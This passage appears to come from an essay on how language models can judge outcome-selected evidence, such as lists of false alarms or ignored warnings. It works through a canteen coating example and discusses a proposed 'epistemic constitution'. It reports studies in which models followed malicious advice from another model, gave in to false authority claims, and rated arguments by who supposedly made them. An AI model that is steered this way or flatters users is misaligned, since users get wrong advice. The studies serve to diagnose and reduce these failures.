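Newer models have a similar problem. In *Under the Influence* (2026), Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, 24 tasks such as finding the best deal among online listings that included a scam. The models succeeded about 71% of the time on their own, 91% with honest suggestions from another model and 31% with malicious ones. But when asked to rate each suggested action, the models gave the harmful ones negative ratings on average.

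Robinson and colleagues then built software that collects these ratings, uses them to update an estimate of how useful the adviser is, and compares that estimate with the model's own ability. The software helped models recover their unaided performance when the advice was malicious and keep most of the benefit when it was honest. This suggests that models may do better when judging the source is a separate step.

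### Sources that a search brings in

Many models now search for documents before answering, so selected sources can enter the prompt without the user choosing them. Li and colleagues tested the effect of retrieved sources on four older models, using 720 questions about which country owns each of 251 disputed territories, and scored the answers by agreement with Wikipedia. Retrieving state media lowered the score in eight of 16 settings and raised it in two. Retrieving Wikipedia articles raised it in seven of eight settings, which is expected because Wikipedia was also the scoring standard.

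Retrieving state media from every country that claimed a territory made a model's answers more consistent across languages than retrieving only one country's media, but it also produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia. The opposed sources did not cancel each other out, just as two opposite lists of warnings do not.

### Why general suspicion is not enough

An obvious remedy is to tell models to be more suspicious. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, tested whether this makes them better judges or just more stubborn. Simulated users challenged seven models' answers to exam questions, sometimes when the answer was wrong and sometimes when it was right. If H is the share of sound corrections that a model accepts and F is the share of false ones it accepts, then its ability to tell them apart is

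d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A model that accepts both kinds of correction equally often scores zero, however trusting or stubborn it is.

Without special instructions, Llama 3.3 70B gave in to 97% of users who claimed authority and were wrong, and to 99% of those who were right. When told to change an answer only for reasons that survived a fresh check, it gave in to 11% and 38%. The instruction therefore made the model much less likely to accept both false claims and valid corrections. GPT-6 Luna was already one of the two best models at telling right users from wrong ones, and the same instruction made it give in less often to both without improving its d′.

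Naming a textbook that the models could not consult made five of the seven more likely to give in to corrections, and four of them worse at telling good corrections from bad ones. A collection of warnings that cites many sources could have the same effect on a model that cannot look those sources up.

### A procedure for selected evidence

Giving a model specific questions to answer therefore seems better than giving it a general warning about bias. The procedure below follows from the arithmetic of selection, but apparently nobody has tested it on models.

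The model should state the claim precisely and choose a reference class before it looks at how the cases ended. "This pesticide is dangerous" could mean that it kills bees at normal doses or that it gives farm workers cancer, and the two kinds of warning may have different track records.

Some new risks, such as human extinction caused by AI, have no fair reference class. The model can try several loosely related classes, such as warnings about weapons or about earlier kinds of automation, but if their rates differ widely, its answer should state that the historical record doesn't settle the question. The estimate then has to rest on arguments about how the harm would happen, and the range should be wide. Deriving a precise number from the history of bicycles or asbestos would be worse than having no base rate.

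Next, the model should check whether each source gives the rule used to select its cases and the number of cases the collector examined. Without these, the collector's motive is a reasonable guide to which cases are missing.

But a source's motive doesn't make its argument wrong. If a chemical company points out that the untreated rats in a study also ate the chemical, anyone with the study's data can check, and the company's profits are irrelevant. In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, Loi (2026) similarly distinguishes claims that a reader can verify from testimony that the reader has to trust. The speaker's identity matters only for testimony. Most collections contain both, because a reader can check the individual entries but has to trust the implied claim that they are typical.

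Models don't reliably separate these questions. In an experiment that Loi describes, GPT-6 Sol rated the strength of a national-security argument about AI policy at 0.64 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to College Republicans, and at 0.36 when the prompt attributed the same words to CODEPINK, an anti-war group. A civil-rights argument scored 0.72 and 0.74 under the same two attributions. A general preference for one group would have raised that group's scores on both arguments, so the ratings apparently depended on how well each argument suited its supposed author. It would be reasonable to doubt that CODEPINK wrote the national-security argument, but that doubt is no reason to rate the argument as weaker.

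The model should then count independent cases instead of mentions. Twelve articles about the same cranberry scare are one case. Articles that share an unusual detail or a misquotation probably share a source. A model can do this fairly well for documents in the prompt, but much less well for material from its training data.

After that, the model should look for a sample that nobody chose by outcome, even a small one. This step also addresses the most serious objection to the procedure, which is that a model cannot inspect its own training corpus. Its initial estimates of how often warnings come true and how biased collectors usually are both come from that corpus, so it could run through the whole procedure and end up where it started. Outside information can correct this at least in part, though more reasoning cannot. The model should therefore give a well-documented sample more weight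 than its initial estimate, and treat the anecdotes from its training data as a list of unknown origin. Developers could also measure the skew in advance. If tests showed that a model's estimates for this class were too low by 1 on the log-odds scale, it could correct an estimate of 20% to about 40%.

If there is no such sample, the model can estimate a range for the inclusion ratio and work out which base rates fit the list. That range will often be so wide that the list provides almost no information about the base rate.

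Even if every source has some motive, a model can allow for this and still have evidence to use. Selection undermines only the inference from the share of warnings on a list that are true to the share of all warnings that are true. The model can still learn other things from the list, such as how institutions neglect sound warnings and how tests on rats can mislead.

The model should then turn to evidence about the particular technology, such as how much of it reaches people, what it does to the body and what happened in trials. This evidence usually matters more than the base rate. Finally, the model should report a range and the assumptions behind it, so that the user can see which ones to question.

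### A user who cites only foolish fears

Suppose the manager of a school canteen is choosing lunch boxes with a new grease-proof coating. A university chemist has warned that the coating gets into hot food and damages the liver. The manager gives a language model 25 old newspaper clippings about foolish fears of technologies such as bicycles, radio and elevators, writes that technology panics are always wrong, and asks whether it is safe to ignore the chemist.

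The radium paint that killed the dial painters is a counterexample to "always", but that one case doesn't show that the chemist is right. The claim to assess is that children who eat from these boxes every school day will suffer detectable liver damage. A suitable reference class is publicised health warnings about products, and many of the manager's clippings fall outside it.

The manager does not know how the collector chose the clippings, but Mazur's sample, in which 58% of health warnings proved true, can help the manager infer it. If 58% were the true rate and the collector had picked cases at random, a list of 25 with no true warnings would turn up less than once in two billion tries. If the collector was 20 times as likely to include a false alarm as a true warning, about 19% of lists of 25 would contain no true warnings, and at 50 times, about 50% would. The list is therefore what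 one would expect from a collector looking for foolish fears, and it provides almost no evidence about the base rate.

Mazur's sample is a better starting point, though it is small and old. Sampling error alone gives a range of 41% to 74%. The model might widen this to between 30% and 75%, because researchers dispute some of the verdicts and regulators may now catch more hazards before a product goes on sale. It should present the size of this adjustment as a judgement.

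Suppose laboratory tests confirm that the coating gets into hot food. Rats developed liver damage, but only at 2,000 times the dose a child would get, and nobody has studied people. The model might estimate that evidence like this is two to four times as common for false alarms as for true warnings. At the low end, a 30% chance is odds of 0.43, and dividing by four gives 0.11, or about 10%. At the high end, a 75% chance is odds of 3, and dividing by two gives 1.5, or 60%. The chance that the chemist is right is therefore between about 10% and 60%.

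The reply to the manager does not need all this arithmetic. It should explain that the clippings show people sometimes panic over harmless things but don't show how often, because whoever collected them seems to have left out the warnings that came true. It should add that about half of the publicised health warnings in a fairer but small sample proved right, and that the evidence on this coating is thin and somewhat reassuring. It should then give the range of 10% to 60% and say that a study at realistic doses would narrow that range most.

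The manager's decision also depends on the alternatives. If plain cardboard boxes cost a penny more each, a 10% chance that the coated ones harm children's livers is easily enough reason to buy the plain ones until someone does that study. If the coated boxes were the only way to keep the canteen open, using them for a term might be justified given the same range. A model that only called the warning "unproven" would not help the manager with either decision.

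### A user who cites only ignored warnings

Suppose the manager of another canteen asks about the same boxes but pastes in the 14 case histories from the first *Late lessons* report. This manager writes that early warnings are always right, so the coating must be dangerous.

The model should answer this manager in the same way. Saccharin was a false alarm, which is enough to refute "always". If 58% of warnings were true, only about one random list of 14 in 2,000 would contain no false alarms, so this list, too, is mainly evidence that someone was looking for cases of one kind. Mazur's sample and the evidence on the coating have not changed, so the range is still 10% to 60%. The model has to disappoint both managers by telling the first that the warning may well be right and the second that it may well be wrong.

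A researcher could test this by asking a model about the coating with no list, with the foolish fears, and with the ignored warnings. The prompts should leave out the managers' opinions, because the model might otherwise just agree with the user. If the model answered 20% after the foolish fears and 50% after the ignored warnings, the gap would be 1.4 on the log-odds scale. Nearly all of that gap would be an error, since both lists are plainly selected and neither contains any evidence about the coating.

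The model should judge both managers' lists by the same criteria. Giving every source equal weight or always settling near the middle would be false balance, the mistake of presenting a well-supported view and a poorly supported one as equals. If a third manager sent a collection whose compiler had examined every warning in an agency's files for ten years and reported all of them, that collection would deserve far more weight than either of the other lists.

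Strong evidence about a particular case should also outweigh any base rate. A parent who asks whether the MMR vaccine causes autism, for example, should hear that large studies found no link. Starting from Mazur's 58% and presenting the question as open would be a serious mistake.

### Developers' published norms

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists by title several rules from an earlier version that are relevant to the canteen example. These rules require a model to express uncertainty, state its assumptions, avoid factual and reasoning errors, and avoid sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them to please them). The procedure is largely a way to follow these rules when the evidence comes from a collection.

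Two other rules from that version could conflict. One is to assume an objective point of view, and the other is to present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. Presenting a range of perspectives suits questions of values, such as how cautious a school should be with children's health, much better than it suits questions about base rates. How often warnings came true is a matter of fact, even if nobody knows the exact figure. A model could describe the optimists' and pessimists' lists fairly and still leave a user unaware that neither list can show how often warnings came true.

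None of the titles mentions how a source chose its evidence. OpenAI reported that its models followed this version significantly better than its best system from the previous May had followed the spec, but acknowledged plenty of room for improvement. A model could follow these rules perfectly and still fail to notice selected evidence.

### An epistemic constitution

Loi proposes giving AI systems an explicit "epistemic constitution", a set of public norms for how they form and express beliefs. Anthropic already trains its models on written ethical principles, and Loi wants similar principles for handling evidence. At present, a model may apply opposite norms in different conversations. In Loi's earlier tests, Claude Sonnet 4 ended one conversation by stating that an argument's strength should not depend on who makes it, and another by stressing the importance of considering the source.

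Loi compares two designs for a model's constitution. A "Platonic" one would tell the model to judge every argument on its merits and ignore the source. A "Liberal" one would set procedures that people engaged in a shared inquiry could not reasonably reject, and would let the model consider the source when it has to rely on testimony. Loi favours the Liberal design because ignoring the source would discard useful information.

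A statement against the speaker's own interest can deserve extra weight. If an environmental organisation admits that an old chemical scare was groundless, it may lose donors, which is some reason to believe the admission. In the tests, Sonnet 4 reacted to unexpected positions in opposite ways. When the prompt attributed an argument for loosening Germany's limit on public debt to Christian Lindner, a politician known for fiscal restraint, the model raised its rating of the argument from 0.65 to 0.75, reasoning that the economic need must be severe. When the prompt attributed an argument for keeping the limit to a leader of the Social Democrats, the model lowered its rating from 0.65 to 0.60 because the position seemed out of character. Either reaction can be sensible, but the model gave no rule for choosing between them.

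Loi's rule is to give extra credit only if the speaker really made the statement and making it actually harmed the speaker's interests in a way that bears on the speaker's reliability. A manufacturer that warns about its own best-selling product probably meets this test, but one that warns about an old product just as its patented replacement goes on sale probably doesn't, even if the two warnings are identical.

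Several of the constitution's eight principles match steps in the procedure. Calibration requires confidence that fits the evidence, which the model can express as a range. Provenance requires the model to distinguish what it learned in training from what it found in the prompt or through a search, which is important when its memory may be skewed. Gaming resistance requires judgements that stay stable when someone reframes the question, and the test with two opposite lists would be one way to measure that stability.

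The eight principles deal mainly with how the model reasons and whether it should believe a speaker. None covers how a source chose its cases, and even an honest collector can mislead through that choice. A ninth principle could require the model to consider how a body of evidence was collected before drawing a rate from it. This would seem to pass Loi's own test. Industry groups and campaigners could each reasonably object if the model questioned only their lists, but neither has a good reason to reject a rule that applies equally to both.

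Loi doubts that designers can specify good judgement about sources in advance, and would accept two systems reaching different conclusions under the same norms. That seems right for estimating an inclusion ratio, since reasonable people could easily disagree by a factor of five. It is less convincing for the arithmetic, because a model that concludes from 25 selected clippings that warnings are almost never right has made a mistake, however openly it explains its reasoning.

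The proposal also leaves open how to get a model to follow its constitution. A sentence in the prompt may not be enough, since the instruction Basta and colleagues tested mostly made models more stubborn. Software that asks for each judgement separately, like the program Robinson and colleagues built, looks more promising. But that program could rate each suggested action against a clear goal, whereas a reader of old warnings can't tell from an accurate anecdote about bicycles how many other warnings the collector passed over.
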